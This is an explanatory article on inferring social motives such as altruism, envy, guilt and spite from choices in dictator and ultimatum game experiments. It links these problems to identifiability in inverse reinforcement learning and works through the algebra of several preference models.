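# Inferring concern for others from behaviour: when altruism, spite and fairness can be told apart

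## What it takes to identify a motive from behaviour

People help, harm, share with and punish one another, often giving something up to do so. Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers study these choices to estimate how much people care about what others get. They use the estimates in theories of cooperation, wages and taxation, and in designing machines meant to learn what people value by observing what they do. All of this work is difficult because several motives often lead to the same choice, and an observer who knows only the choice cannot tell which motive produced it.

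Suppose an experimenter gives a woman 10 pounds and lets her pass any part of it to a stranger, who has no say. She gives 3 pounds. Economists call this a dictator game, and her gift is ordinary, though slightly generous. Fehr and Charness (2023), in *Social Preferences*, put the average transfer at around 20% of the money. She may have given because she cares how the stranger fares, or because she dislikes having everything while someone else has nothing. She may want to look decent, to the experimenter or to herself, or she may expect the stranger to return the favour. Perhaps she follows a norm of sharing windfalls and has no feelings about this stranger. She may also have misread the instructions and meant to keep all the money.

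Experimenters can remove some of these readings by design. If the two people never learn each other's names and never meet again, the giver has no reason to expect a return or protect a reputation, and Fehr and Charness write that such designs rule out both concerns with certainty. That seems slightly too strong, because a participant who half suspects that someone will find out acts on that suspicion, even if no one can. She may also give to keep a good opinion of herself, which anonymity doesn't prevent. Fehr and Charness call the standard games "a poor tool" for identifying the exact properties of people's concern for others, although they think the games show well enough that the concern exists.

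### From preferences to choices and back

A social preference is a preference that depends on what other people get, or on how they behave, as well as on one's own payoff. Researchers usually write it as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome so that the person prefers outcomes with higher numbers. The simplest version is

$$U = \text{own payoff} + w \times \text{other's payoff}$$

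where $w$ is the altruism weight, the weight a person puts on another's payoff relative to her own. At $w = 0$ she is selfish. At $w = 0.5$ a pound in the stranger's pocket is worth 50 pence in hers. A negative $w$ means spite: she would lower the stranger's payoff for its own sake, whoever is ahead. Inequality aversion needs a different formula, because it is a dislike of unequal payoffs, with one strength for being behind (envy) and another for being ahead (guilt).

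Inferring a utility function from choices is harder than predicting choices from a utility function. Economists use a method called revealed preference, in which they infer what someone prefers from what they choose among the available options. The machine-learning counterpart is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function, the step-by-step equivalent of a utility function, from its sequence of actions in an environment. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and find that the two have arrived at much the same mathematics. Their largest example is a Google Maps project that inferred from 110 million trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

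Choices like these may reveal only a range for the woman's altruism weight, $w$. Suppose the simple formula above holds and she can either keep all 10 pounds or give away 3. If she keeps the money, then $10 \geq 7 + 3w$, so $w$ is at most 1. The experimenter then offers the same choice but triples any gift on its way to the stranger, and this time she gives. That means $7 + 9w \geq 10$, so $w$ is at least 1/3. Her weight is therefore between 1/3 and 1, and repeating the same two questions will never narrow the range. The weight is partially identified, which means the data confine it to a set of values but not to a single one. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018), a survey of more than two dozen terms for identification, counts the revealed-preference inequalities of the economists Afriat and Varian among the early bounds of this sort.

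A parameter is (fully) identified if no other value of it would produce the same behaviour. Two models are observationally equivalent if they predict the same behaviour in the situations observed. Lewbel treats identification as a question that comes before any statistics, and asks what would still be unknown if the observer had unlimited data of the type she has.

### Adding noise

Real people do not answer the same question the same way every time, so a model needs some choice noise, an assumed randomness in how a person turns preferences into choices. Most of the work in both fields uses the softmax rule, which economists call the logit. The probability of choosing option $a$ is

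$$P(a) = \frac{e^{U(a)/\sigma}}{\sum_b e^{U(b)/\sigma}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options on the menu. The parameter $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. As it shrinks towards zero the person always takes the best option, and as it grows she comes to choose at random, with every option equally likely. In between, she chooses better options more often, and small differences in utility matter less than large ones. (Many machine-learning papers write the inverse, $\beta = 1/\sigma$, so that a high number there means little noise.)

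The rule makes estimation possible, but it can also make noise look like altruism. Suppose people choose between keeping 10 pounds and giving away 3. A selfish person with $\sigma = 3$ gives in 27% of trials, purely through noise. A person with an altruism weight of 2/3 and $\sigma = 1$ also gives in 27% of trials. On this menu only the ratio $(1 - w)/\sigma$ affects behaviour, and it is 1/3 for both of them, so an observer could not tell them apart however many times they repeated the choice.

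The observer can also offer each of them a different choice, between 10 pounds and 7 pounds for themselves, with no stranger involved. The selfish person picks the 7 pounds 27% of the time and the altruist 5%. The observer can now work out the noise and the altruism weight separately, provided that people's choices are as noisy when they involve gifts as when they involve only their own money.

But the new menu has to differ enough from the old one. If the experimenter had only topped up the gift so that the stranger received 3.10 instead of 3.00, the altruist would give in about 28% of trials and the selfish person in 27%. Unlimited data would reveal this difference, but an observer would need several thousand choices to see it with any confidence. The altruism weight is then weakly identified, meaning that it is identified in principle, but different values predict almost the same behaviour,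 so estimates are fragile.

Researchers also disagree about what the noise represents. Rawat and Rust explain that economists tend to treat it as passing tastes that the observer cannot see, whereas some machine-learning researchers treat it as error. Both interpretations give the same formula for a one-off choice. But if a person gives in one out of four trials, the economists' interpretation implies that she preferred giving in that trial, while the other implies that she gave by mistake.

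### Three kinds of trouble

An observer can fail to find the motive for three quite different reasons. More data of the same kind cures none of them.

Two different formulas can describe the same preference. For example, "own payoff plus half of the other's" and "a hundred times own payoff plus fifty times the other's" lead to the same choice on every possible menu. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting a reward in dollars or in cents. They prove that multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding the same constant everywhere, never changes what an agent who maximises it does. Both formulas give the other's payoff half the weight of one's own, so researchers lose nothing of interest when they fix a unit, for instance by letting a pound of one's own count as 1.

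Amin and Singh also include the case of a person who is indifferent to everything. Such a person might do anything, including give away 3 pounds, so no experiment can rule out indifference if the observer assumes only that people choose a best option. An experiment can rule it out if the observer assumes the softmax rule, under which an indifferent person would choose every option equally often.

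A more serious problem arises when the preferences differ but lead to the same choices on the menus observed. Suppose one giver is an altruist for whom each further pound matters less the more a person already has, with utility $\ln(\text{own}) + \tfrac{3}{7}\ln(\text{other})$. Another cares nothing for the stranger's welfare but dislikes being ahead, with utility $\text{own} - \tfrac{1}{16}(\text{own} - \text{other})^2$. Out of 10 pounds, both give exactly 3. If the experimenter triples the gift, the altruist still gives 3, leaving herself with 7 and the stranger with 9. The other giver gives only 2, because that already brings the payoffs to 8 and 6, and she would never give so much that the stranger ended up with more than her.

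An observer can narrow down an agent's possible reward functions by watching it in several environments and keeping only those that fit its behaviour in all of them. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can freely rearrange how actions lead to outcomes needs only a few such experiments to recover everything about the reward except its unit and zero point. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a related result for an observer who watches several experts, at least two of whom must act in sufficiently different environments. Both results assume that the reward stays the same across environments. This is often reasonable for robots, but it is an empirical question for people, because a new game may change what they want as well as what they can get.

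Behaviour also depends on what people believe and how they err, not only on what they want, and an observer who sees only behaviour has too few facts to infer all three. A selfish giver who expects the stranger to repay 3 pounds with 4 makes the same gift as an altruist who expects nothing back. As the 27% example showed, a selfish giver who makes mistakes can also behave the same way as a careful altruist. Rawat and Rust point out that, in a general sequential problem, preferences and beliefs together contain more unknowns than there are numbers in the complete table of choice probabilities.

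Researchers usually assume either what people believe or what they want, then infer the other from behaviour. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true odds, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. Rawat and Rust also cite a study of professional tennis that did the reverse, inferring servers' beliefs about where to aim from the undisputed assumption that they want to win the game. That approach doesn't work for generosity, because what people want is the very thing in dispute.

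It is also hard to separate a person's motives from her errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no simple model of human choice will ever be entirely right, and they mention impossibility theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann on learning a person's wants and her pattern of errors from the same behaviour. They also find that even a mild mistake about how actions lead to outcomes can produce a very large mistake in the inferred reward. To get further, the observer needs either another type of information, such as what people say they expect or how noisy their choices are when no stranger is involved, or an assumption the observer is prepared to defend.

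### Predicting choices and knowing motives

Someone who only wants to predict behaviour does not need to identify the motive. An observer who has seen people give 3 pounds in 27% of trials can correctly predict 27% for tomorrow without knowing why they give. She can also present this forecast as a theory of motives. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always set the utility of each option equal to the logarithm of how often people choose it. In the example, that gives −1.31 for giving and −0.31 for keeping, and the softmax rule with $\sigma = 1$ converts these utilities back into 27% and 73%. The fit is perfect, but the utilities contain no information beyond the observed frequencies.

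The two models can be told apart when the situation changes. If the gift is tripled, the noisy selfish person still gives in 27% of trials, while the altruist with a weight of 2/3 now gives in 95%. Economists care about motives because knowing them helps predict behaviour in new situations. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past behaviour shows little about what a lower tax would do. To forecast that, researchers first had to estimate what car buyers want.

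Skalse and Abate prove in general that if the observer has the right model of how people choose, the remaining ambiguity about the reward does no harm as long as she uses what she learned in the same environment. This guarantee fails if actions lead to even slightly different outcomes in a new environment. For any observed behaviour, two reward functions then both fit it but are as far apart in the new environment as their measure of distance allows. This is partly because problems with several steps allow "reward shaping", which moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing behaviour. This is a worst case, and an observer who sensibly restricts what the reward can look like may do much better.

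Not every forecast requires knowing the full motive. The earlier example of the woman whose altruism weight lies between 1/3 and 1 shows this, assuming no noise in her choices. If the experimenter quadruples the gift, any weight above 1/4 is enough for her to give, so we can predict that she will give without knowing her exact weight. If he only doubles it, she gives when her weight exceeds 1/2, and we can't predict her choice because her weight could be above or below that.

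Some uses require knowing a person's motive, not just predicting what they will do. Skalse and Abate distinguish between imitating a person, where it doesn't matter whether the inferred wants are the real ones, and trying to understand what the person wants, where it matters a great deal. A machine that handles the woman's money could copy her 3-pound gifts without error for years, but whether this helps her depends on why she gave. If she cares about strangers, the machine should keep giving, but if she misread a form, it should have stopped at the first gift.

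To support a claim about someone's motive, a researcher therefore has to state which explanations could account for the behaviour, why the available data cannot distinguish between them, what change of design or further information could, and what would still be uncertain after that.

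## Dividing money with a passive stranger

The dictator game removes many of the reasons people have for sharing. The stranger cannot refuse the money, repay it or punish a small gift, so the giver doesn't have to guess what he will do. But in the usual version, where she divides a fixed sum, we still can't tell from her choice whether she gives out of altruism or out of guilt, meaning a dislike of having more than the other person.

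Suppose the woman with 10 pounds gives away an amount $g$, up to half of the money. The stranger's payoff rises by $g$, and the gap between them shrinks from 10 to $10 - 2g$. Because the sum is fixed, she cannot raise the stranger's payoff without also narrowing the gap. If she is an altruist with weight $w$, the gift changes her utility by $-g + wg$. If she cares nothing for the stranger's payoff but loses $\beta$ for every pound of the gap, it changes her utility by $-g + 2\beta g$. These changes are equal when $w = 2\beta$. For example, an altruist with a weight of 0.6 and a guilty person with $\beta = 0.3$ both lose 1.2 by giving 3 pounds, and they value every other gift up to 5 pounds equally too. If their choices are equally noisy, an observer could not tell them apart from any number of choices among these gifts.

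Gifts above 5 pounds would separate altruism from a concern for equality, because each further pound widens the gap between the two people. But few people give that much. *The Geometry of Distributional Preferences and a Non-Parametric Identification Approach* (Kerschbamer, 2013) lists this among the regular findings about the game, along with a sizeable group who give exactly half. The cluster at half is some evidence that people care about equality. An altruist with utility $\ln(\text{own}) + \ln(\text{other})$ would also give half, but it would be odd if so many people happened to put a weight of exactly 1 on the other person's term.

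### Two functions that are really one

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed what became the standard function for inequality aversion:

$$U = \text{own} - \alpha \max(\text{other} - \text{own}, 0) - \beta \max(\text{own} - \text{other}, 0)$$

Here $\alpha$ is envy and $\beta$ is guilt. Only one of the two penalties applies at a time, depending on who has more. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, instead wrote utility as a weighted average of the two payoffs, with a weight that depends on who is ahead:

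$$U = \begin{cases} (1-\rho)\,\text{own} + \rho\,\text{other} & \text{when ahead} \\ (1-\sigma)\,\text{own} + \sigma\,\text{other} & \text{when behind} \end{cases}$$

(Their full function also lowers both weights when the other person has behaved badly, which a passive stranger has no chance to do.)

The Fehr-Schmidt and Charness-Rabin functions are the same function written with different parameters. When the chooser is ahead, the Fehr-Schmidt function is $\text{own} - \beta(\text{own} - \text{other})$, which equals $(1-\beta)\,\text{own} + \beta\,\text{other}$, so the weight on the other person, $\rho$, equals the guilt parameter $\beta$. When she is behind, it is $(1+\alpha)\,\text{own} - \alpha\,\text{other}$, so the weight $\sigma$ is $-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the envy parameter. The two pairs of economists disagree about the values. Fehr and Schmidt expected people to mind being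 behind at least as much as being ahead, which makes $\sigma$ negative for anyone who feels guilt. Charness and Rabin thought that many people put a positive weight on the stranger even when he has more.

The weights in each line add up to 1, so $\rho$ is the stranger's share of the total weight. We divide $\rho$ by the weight on one's own payoff to get the altruism weight as defined earlier. If $\rho$ is 0.4, the altruism weight is $0.4/0.6$, so a pound for the stranger is worth about 67 pence of one's own.

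We can now draw a plane with $\rho$ on the horizontal axis and $\sigma$ on the vertical one. Altruism is the upper right quarter, inequality aversion the lower right and spite the lower left. Kerschbamer also names the types that lie on the axes, which gives nine in all:

| | Harms the other when ahead ($\rho < 0$) | Neutral when ahead ($\rho = 0$) | Helps the other when ahead ($\rho > 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
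| Helps when behind ($\sigma > 0$) | equality aversion | "kiss-up" | altruism |
| Neutral when behind ($\sigma = 0$) | "kick-down" | selfishness | maximin |
| Harms when behind ($\sigma < 0$) | spite | envy | inequality aversion |

Maximin means wanting to raise whichever payoff is lower. Kerschbamer included "kick-down" and "kiss-up" only for completeness.

Charness and Rabin used one-off choices in Barcelona and Berkeley as evidence of where people fall on this plane. The table below gives six of these choices, with the chooser's payoff first in each pair. The last column follows from their function if we ignore noise.

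| First option or second option | Chose the second | Weights that favour the second |
|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) or (400, 750) | 69% | $\sigma \geq 0$ |
| (400, 400) or (375, 750) | about half | $\sigma \geq 1/15$ |
| (200, 800) or (0, 0) | none of 36 | $\sigma \leq -1/3$ |
| (700, 200) or (600, 600) | 73% | $\rho \geq 1/5$ |
| (800, 0) or (400, 400) | 22% | $\rho \geq 1/2$ |
| (600, 300) or (500, 700) | 33% | $3\rho + 2\sigma \geq 1$ |

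Only the choice that starts from (800, 0) divides a fixed sum, which makes the others more informative. About half of the choosers gave up 25 units so that someone who would otherwise have been level with them could have 350 more, which neither guilt nor envy can explain. In the choices that start from (700, 200) and (600, 300), helping cost the chooser 100 units and gave the other person 400, but far more people helped when they would end up level than when they would end up behind. If the groups are comparable, roughly half of the choosers had a $\rho$ between 1/5 and 1/2, but this figure is rough because the samples behind those two limits were only 22 and 32 people.

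Charness and Rabin also fitted one pair of weights to 903 decisions, including games in which the other player had moved first, and got a $\rho$ of 0.42 and a $\sigma$ of −0.01. The average $\sigma$ of nearly zero describes these people poorly, because about half of them would pay to help someone who ended up ahead, while almost a third denied such a person 350 units at no cost to themselves. Charness and Rabin warn that pooling handles such differences crudely and that the fitted weights depend on which games they chose.

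The 31% who kept the stranger at 400 could be inequality averse or spiteful, since both have a negative $\sigma$. A choice between leaving the stranger with the same amount as the chooser and leaving him with less can separate the two. Charness and Rabin report such a choice from a study by Charness and Grosskopf, in which the chooser received 600 whatever she did. About 33% preferred that the other person get 600 rather than 900, but only about 11% preferred that he get 400 rather than 600. So about a third of the people who look envious may be spiteful.

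### Adding altruism as a separate motive

Researchers often want to measure altruism, envy and guilt side by side, and the obvious way to do this is to give each its own weight:

$$U = V\,\text{own} + W\,\text{other} - a\max(\text{other} - \text{own}, 0) - b\max(\text{own} - \text{other}, 0)$$

$V$ is the weight on one's own payoff, $W$ is altruism, $a$ is envy and $b$ is guilt. No set of choices can reveal all four, because replacing $(V, W, a, b)$ by $(V-c,\; W+c,\; a+c,\; b-c)$ leaves the chooser's utility unchanged for any number $c$. Her utility is $(V-b)\,\text{own} + (W+b)\,\text{other}$ when she is ahead and $(V+a)\,\text{own} + (W-a)\,\text{other}$ when she is behind, and $c$ cancels from every bracket.

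A woman with $V = 1$, $W = 0.2$, $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$ has three times as much guilt as envy. Setting $c = 0.2$ gives a second woman with $V = 0.8$, $W = 0.4$, $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, who is twice as altruistic and has three times as much envy as guilt. If each keeps 7 pounds and the stranger gets 3, the first woman's utility is $7 + 0.6 - 1.2 = 6.4$ and the second's is $5.6 + 1.2 - 0.4 = 6.4$. If each keeps 4 pounds and the stranger gets 9, both have a utility of 5.3. The two women assign the same utility to every possible division between two people, so offering them more divisions cannot tell them apart.

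The choices do identify how the chooser trades her own money for the stranger's, both when she is ahead, $(W+b)/(V-b)$, and when she is behind, $(W-a)/(V+a)$. For both women these slopes are about 0.71 and 0.09. Once we fix a unit, the choices also identify the sum of envy and guilt, $a + b$, because it equals the weight on the stranger when ahead minus the weight when behind, but they don't identify how much of the sum is envy and how much is guilt. Fixing $V$ at 1 doesn't settle this if the amount of noise is also unknown, because we can then rescale all the weights and the noise together and choose $c$ to bring $V$ back to 1.

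This is harmless for predicting how someone divides money between herself and one other person, like measuring a reward in cents instead of dollars. But people use "altruism" and "guilt" to mean more than a pair of slopes. We might expect a guilty giver to lose interest in giving if she could no longer compare her payoff with the stranger's, and an altruist to keep giving. To test that, an experimenter would have to change what the giver knows as well as the amounts on offer.

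### Varying the price of giving

Wider menus can't separate the four weights, but they can measure the two slopes much better than a fixed sum can. James Andreoni and John Miller did this in 2002 by giving each participant eight dictator games with different budgets and prices of giving, so that a pound for the recipient could cost the giver more or less than a pound.

They first checked whether people's choices were consistent, using the General Axiom of Revealed Preference. If a person's choices imply, directly or through a chain of other choices, that she likes one division at least as much as a second, the axiom forbids her from choosing the second when she could have had the first with money left over. Suppose a woman with 10 pounds gives away 8, so she has 2 and the stranger has 8. In another game she has 6 pounds, any gift is tripled, and she gives away 1, so she has 5 and the stranger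 has 3. She could have had (5, 3) in the first game with 2 pounds left over, and (2, 8) in the second with more than a pound left over. If she always has some use for spare money, each choice implies that she prefers the division she chose to the other one, so no stable utility function fits both choices.

According to Kerschbamer's summary of the study, most participants passed the consistency test, so their giving was orderly enough to analyse as a preference. But a consistent altruist and a consistent inequality-averse person both pass. To tell people apart, Andreoni and Miller compared how they responded to the price of giving. The choices of 23% fitted pure selfishness exactly. Another 6% behaved as if they wanted the largest total, whoever received it, and 14% equalised the two payoffs at every price. Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the closest of these patterns.

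The equalisers are hard to interpret. Charness and Rabin point out that Andreoni and Miller took them to be pursuing everyone's welfare, although people who dislike inequality behave the same way. For example, if a pound for the recipient costs between a third of a pound and 3 pounds, anyone with a guilt parameter $\beta$ above 3/4 also equalises every time. Going past equality would cost her money, so stopping there doesn't show whether she would mind the stranger having more if it cost her nothing. People who go past equality are more informative, because inequality aversion rules out giving money to someone who is already getting more. Charness and Rabin note that many of Andreoni and Miller's participants did this.

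Kerschbamer stresses another weakness of games in which giving is costly. Selfish, envious and spiteful people all give nothing, so the observer cannot distinguish them. Andreoni and Miller added some budgets in which both payoffs could rise or fall together, but Kerschbamer argues that these do not guarantee a correct classification. He also repeats a worry about the framing: a participant who can only give or do nothing may give because she thinks that the experimenter expects it. (Later experiments let people take money as well.)

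Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits extended the design in 2007 to 50 decisions per person. Some of their menus had steps, along which the giver could change the other person's payoff without changing their own, and so show goodwill or ill will at no cost. By Kerschbamer's account, 49% of their participants put their own money first and the other person's second, while 13% were plainly self-interested. A standard dictator game would not separate these two groups, because both would keep everything. A further 13% cared about both payoffs, 6% were competitive and 19% were mixed. However, none of the menus let people pay to reduce the other's payoff, so Kerschbamer doubts that the design can cleanly identify competitiveness, envy or inequality aversion.

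Fisman and his colleagues also ran games with two recipients. These games separate how much of her own money a person will give up for others from how she trades off one recipient's payoff against the other's. Suppose she has 10 pounds and can move a pound from someone with 6 to someone with 2. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function she is indifferent, because her total lead over the two stays the same. If she reliably favours the poorer one, she cares about something other than her own position. Charness and Rabin found in their three-person games that people do care how money is distributed among others.

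### Two lists of choices

Kerschbamer designed a test to find the sign of each slope without assuming a particular utility function. He assumes that a person can rank the options, always wants more for herself if the other's payoff stays the same, and wishes the other well or ill depending only on which of them has more. The last assumption excludes someone who thinks it fair to have 20% more than others but unfair to have 30% more.

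In a small version with amounts chosen for illustration, each question offers the participant a choice between an equal division, 10 pounds each, and an alternative. On one list, the alternative gives the stranger 14 pounds and the participant 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12, so it always leaves her behind. On the other list, the alternative gives the stranger 6 pounds and the participant the same five amounts, so it always leaves her ahead. Because the alternative pays her more in each successive row, she should switch to it from the equal division at most once on each list.

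Suppose on the first list she rejects 8 pounds with 14 for the stranger but accepts 9 with 14. She pays 1 pound to give him 4 more but refuses to pay 2, so her altruism weight when behind is between 1/4 and 1/2, at least over this range of payoffs. On the second list, suppose she rejects 11 pounds with 6 for the stranger but accepts 12 with 6. She gives up 1 pound to save him from losing 4 but refuses to give up 2, so her weight when ahead is also between 1/4 and 1/2. This puts her in the altruism corner of the plane. If she had taken 9 pounds with 6 for the stranger, she would have paid to push him below her, and her weight when ahead would be negative.

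Kerschbamer turns each switching row into a score. With five rows per list, the score when behind is 3.5 minus the number of the row where the person first leaves the equal division, and the score when ahead is that row number minus 3.5. The woman above switches in row 2 of the first list and row 5 of the second, so she scores 1.5 on both. Positive scores mean goodwill and negative scores mean ill will. The test can't establish that someone is exactly neutral, because each switching row only gives a range for the weight. Someone who switches in row 3 of the first list has a weight between 0 and 1/4, and the researcher has to decide how small a weight counts as selfish. Smaller steps in the person's own payoff, or a larger difference in the stranger's, narrow that range.

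When Kerschbamer ran the test, fewer than 5% of participants switched more than once or in the wrong direction. About 95% showed at least as much goodwill when ahead as when behind. Apart from selfishness, the most common types were altruism and maximin. Fewer than a quarter made choices consistent with any form of inequality aversion, and fewer than 7% with spite.

These results depend on fewer assumptions than a fitted parameter, but they support a weaker conclusion. A positive score when ahead could come from altruism or guilt, and Kerschbamer does not try to determine how much comes from each. He suggests longer lists to separate altruists from people who want the largest total. In the example, he could add a row with 5 pounds for her and 14 for the stranger. Someone who wants the largest total would choose 10 each, because that totals 20 pounds rather than 19, but a person who valued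 the stranger's money at more than 1.25 times her own would choose the 5 and 14.

### Seven parameters for 73 students

In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025, revised 2026), Stanley, Zhang and Lewis try to measure separately the motives that Kerschbamer left combined. Seventy-three undergraduates played dictator games online in groups of four to eight. Each game offered two allocations, with payoffs to both people drawn at random from 1 to 5 points, which makes 625 possible games. Each student made about 120 choices or predictions of another student's choice, with eight seconds for each. They earned course credit instead of money.

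The researchers then fitted 526 utility functions, built by switching 17 features on and off, such as separate weights for envy and guilt, or curvature in how payoffs count. They ranked the functions with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and charges for every extra parameter. If $x$ is the chooser's payoff and $y$ is the other student's, the winning function for option A against option B is

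$$U(A) = V(x_A - x_B)^{\gamma_1} + W(y_A - y_B)^{\gamma_2} - a\max(y_A - x_A, 0)^{\gamma_3} - b\max(x_A - y_A, 0)^{\gamma_3}$$

The exponents allow large differences to count for more or less than in proportion to their size. On average, the students put a weight $V$ of 0.68 on their own payoff, 0.05 on altruism ($W$), 0.02 on envy and 0.26 on guilt. The average exponents were 0.83 for one's own payoff, 1.34 for the other's and 1.38 for inequality. Stanley and colleagues conclude that guilt outweighs envy, contrary to what Fehr and Schmidt expected. They report that it did so for 68% of the students.

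The Fehr-Schmidt function came 292nd in this ranking and the Charness-Rabin function 268th. The algebra above shows that the two are the same function, so the difference in rank must come from how the researchers restricted or coded the parameters, and the exact ranks probably don't mean much.

The order of envy and guilt is a bigger problem, because choices don't determine which is larger when the function is linear. If all the exponents were 1, a student with an own weight of 0.59, altruism of 0.14, envy of 0.20 and guilt of 0.07 would make the same choices as one with the average weights, even though altruism would be three times as large and envy would outweigh guilt. (The shift in $V$ and $W$ is half the shift in $a$ and $b$ here, because the winning function counts the difference between the two options' payoffs twice.)

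Only the exponents prevent a shift in the weights from leaving every choice unchanged. At their average values, a gap of 4 points counts 6.8 times as much as a gap of 1, whereas a gain of 4 points for oneself counts only 3.2 times as much as a gain of 1. The weights are therefore identified in principle, but only if each motive has the curvature that the function assigns to it and the researchers can estimate that curvature well.

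The researchers checked the estimates by simulating students with known parameters and then estimating those parameters from 60 choices per student. The correlation between true and recovered values was 0.86 for altruism, 0.71 for envy and 0.60 for guilt, but only 0.39 for the exponent on one's own payoff and 0.37 for the exponent on inequality. The simulated students all chose according to the winning function, and their exponents covered the whole permitted range, with many far from 1. For a real student whose exponents are close to 1, the three motives are weakly identified at best.

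Some evidence supports keeping the altruism term and the separate exponents. Dropping the altruism term worsened the BIC by about 442 points, and forcing all the terms to share one exponent worsened it by about 193, both large differences. The students' choices seem to have some curvature that a linear function misses. But a different function, which measures payoffs as gains and losses around the midpoint of 3, fitted 37 of the 73 students better. The exponents that separate envy from guilt therefore belong to a function that is not the best description of about half the students' choices.

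Stanley and colleagues write that envy and guilt become independently identified once each has its own weight. This is false for the linear function when all four weights are free. As a linear check, they also compare an envious agent ($a = 0.75$, $b = 0.25$) with a guilty one ($a = 0.25$, $b = 0.75$) across a grid of own and altruism weights. The guilty agent fitted better where the own weight was high and the altruism weight low, which is where most students' estimates lie. But in the linear function, the guilty agent with $V = 0.7$ and $W = 0$ is the same as the envious agent with $V = 0.2$ and $W = 0.5$, so the check cannot independently support the order.

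The fitting procedure may even bias the estimates slightly towards guilt. To steady the search, the researchers added a small penalty that pulls the own weight towards 1 and altruism towards 0. Where the choices barely distinguish one set of weights from another, this penalty can determine the result, and in the linear case it pulls towards more guilt and less envy. It is hard to know how much it mattered here.

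The estimate of the sum of envy and guilt is more reliable. It averages about 0.27, which suggests that the students cared more about the other person when ahead than when behind. Charness and Rabin found the same pattern, with a weight on the other person's payoff of 0.42 when ahead and roughly zero when behind. The choices of 95% of Kerschbamer's participants also fit it. Agreement across three different designs is better evidence than any one estimate.

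Stanley and colleagues also report that people weigh their own payoff about nine times as much as the other's. They averaged the individual ratios of the 30 students who remained after they excluded those with negative weights, and a few people with tiny altruism weights can raise such an average a lot. The same students put an average of 0.755 of their weight on themselves, which is closer to three to one. A third of all the choosers had negative altruism weights, which the researchers interpret as spite or sadism. But a student with $W = -0.1$ and guilt of 0.4 still puts a positive weight on the other's payoff when ahead, so a negative $W$ alone is not spite in the sense used here. This may partly explain why their figure is so much higher than Kerschbamer's 7%.

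Another possible reason is that the students met the same people repeatedly, swapped roles, saw what others had chosen and could look up the chance of another meeting. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that this probably affected the choices, and that many students may have cooperated more than they would have with someone they would never meet again. A student might also have harmed someone who had been mean to her in an earlier round. The function has no term for either motive, so the fitted weights would make cooperation in the hope of later favours look like concern for others, and retaliation look like spite.

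## Rejected ultimatum offers, and whether the motive carries over to other games

The ultimatum game adds a veto to the dictator game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum such as 10 pounds, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects. If she accepts, they split the money that way, and if she rejects, both get nothing. A responder who wanted only money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expected this and also wanted only money would offer the smallest positive amount he could.

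Fehr and Charness report that responders across the globe reject uneven offers and that proposers often anticipate this, so responders receive roughly 40% of the money on average. They also note that many behaviours found in such games persist with stakes of up to $10,000.

Suppose a man offers a woman 2 pounds out of 10 and she rejects it. She has paid 2 pounds to take 8 from him, so if she understood the rules, she isn't purely selfish. She may be envious and dislike having 2 when he has 8, however the split came about. She may be spiteful and willing to pay to lower his payoff even if he had less than she did. She may be retaliating because he treated her badly when he could have done better. Economists call this intention-based reciprocity, a willingness to reward people who meant well and hurt people who meant badly. Or she may be following a moral rule that she would want everyone to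 follow, whatever she feels about him.

### One threshold, three motives

Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, accepting an offer of $s$ pounds (up to 5) is worth $s - \alpha(10 - 2s)$ to the responder, because the proposer ends up with $10 - 2s$ more than she does. Rejecting is worth 0. She therefore rejects any offer below

$$s^* = \frac{10\alpha}{1 + 2\alpha}$$

With an envy parameter $\alpha$ of 0.5, she rejects offers below 2.50 pounds, and with $\alpha = 4$ she rejects offers below 4.44 pounds. She never rejects an equal split, however high her $\alpha$, because the proposer then gets no more than she does.

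If she is spiteful instead of envious, with an altruism weight of $-k$, accepting is worth $s - k(10 - s)$, so she rejects any offer below $10k/(1+k)$. This is the same threshold as before if $k = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$. For example, a spite of 1/3 and an envy of 0.5 both give a threshold of 2.50 pounds. With these values, the spiteful woman's utility is two-thirds of the envious woman's at every offer up to half. Because the utilities are proportional, choice noise doesn't help to tell the two women apart unless the observer knows how noisy each of them is.

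Retaliation can also produce the same numbers. In Charness and Rabin's full utility function, a parameter $\theta$ sets how much less weight a person puts on someone else's payoff when that person misbehaves. If the responder is otherwise indifferent to the payoffs of people ahead of her, and she counts every offer below half as misbehaviour, $\theta$ replaces $\alpha$ in the formula. With $\theta = 0.5$, she again rejects everything below 2.50 pounds.

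As in the dictator choices, a chance to harm someone who isn't ahead separates spite from envy. The envious woman chooses 6 pounds for herself and 4 for the stranger over 5.50 for herself and 1 for the stranger. The woman with a spite of 1/3 chooses the 5.50, because the stranger's loss of 3 pounds is worth more to her than the 50 pence she gives up.

Adding responders to the ultimatum game can change behaviour without changing anyone's motives. Fehr and Charness report that rejections of uneven offers fall dramatically when several responders compete and the proposer needs only one of them to accept. Suppose a woman with an envy of 0.5 toward the proposer is offered 1 pound out of 10 and expects someone else to accept if she doesn't. Accepting is worth $1 - 0.5 \times 8 = -3$, and rejecting is worth $-0.5 \times 9 = -4.5$, because the proposer keeps his 9 pounds anyway. So she accepts, even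 though she is as envious as before. A spiteful or vengeful woman would also accept, because rejecting wouldn't reduce the proposer's payoff.

Charness and Rabin objected in 2002 that the games used to support inequality-aversion models did not separate envy from retaliation. People could reduce inequality by lowering both payoffs only when the other player had just given them a reason to retaliate. Envy also fitted the data well partly because the games gave people no plausible way to harm someone that would increase inequality.

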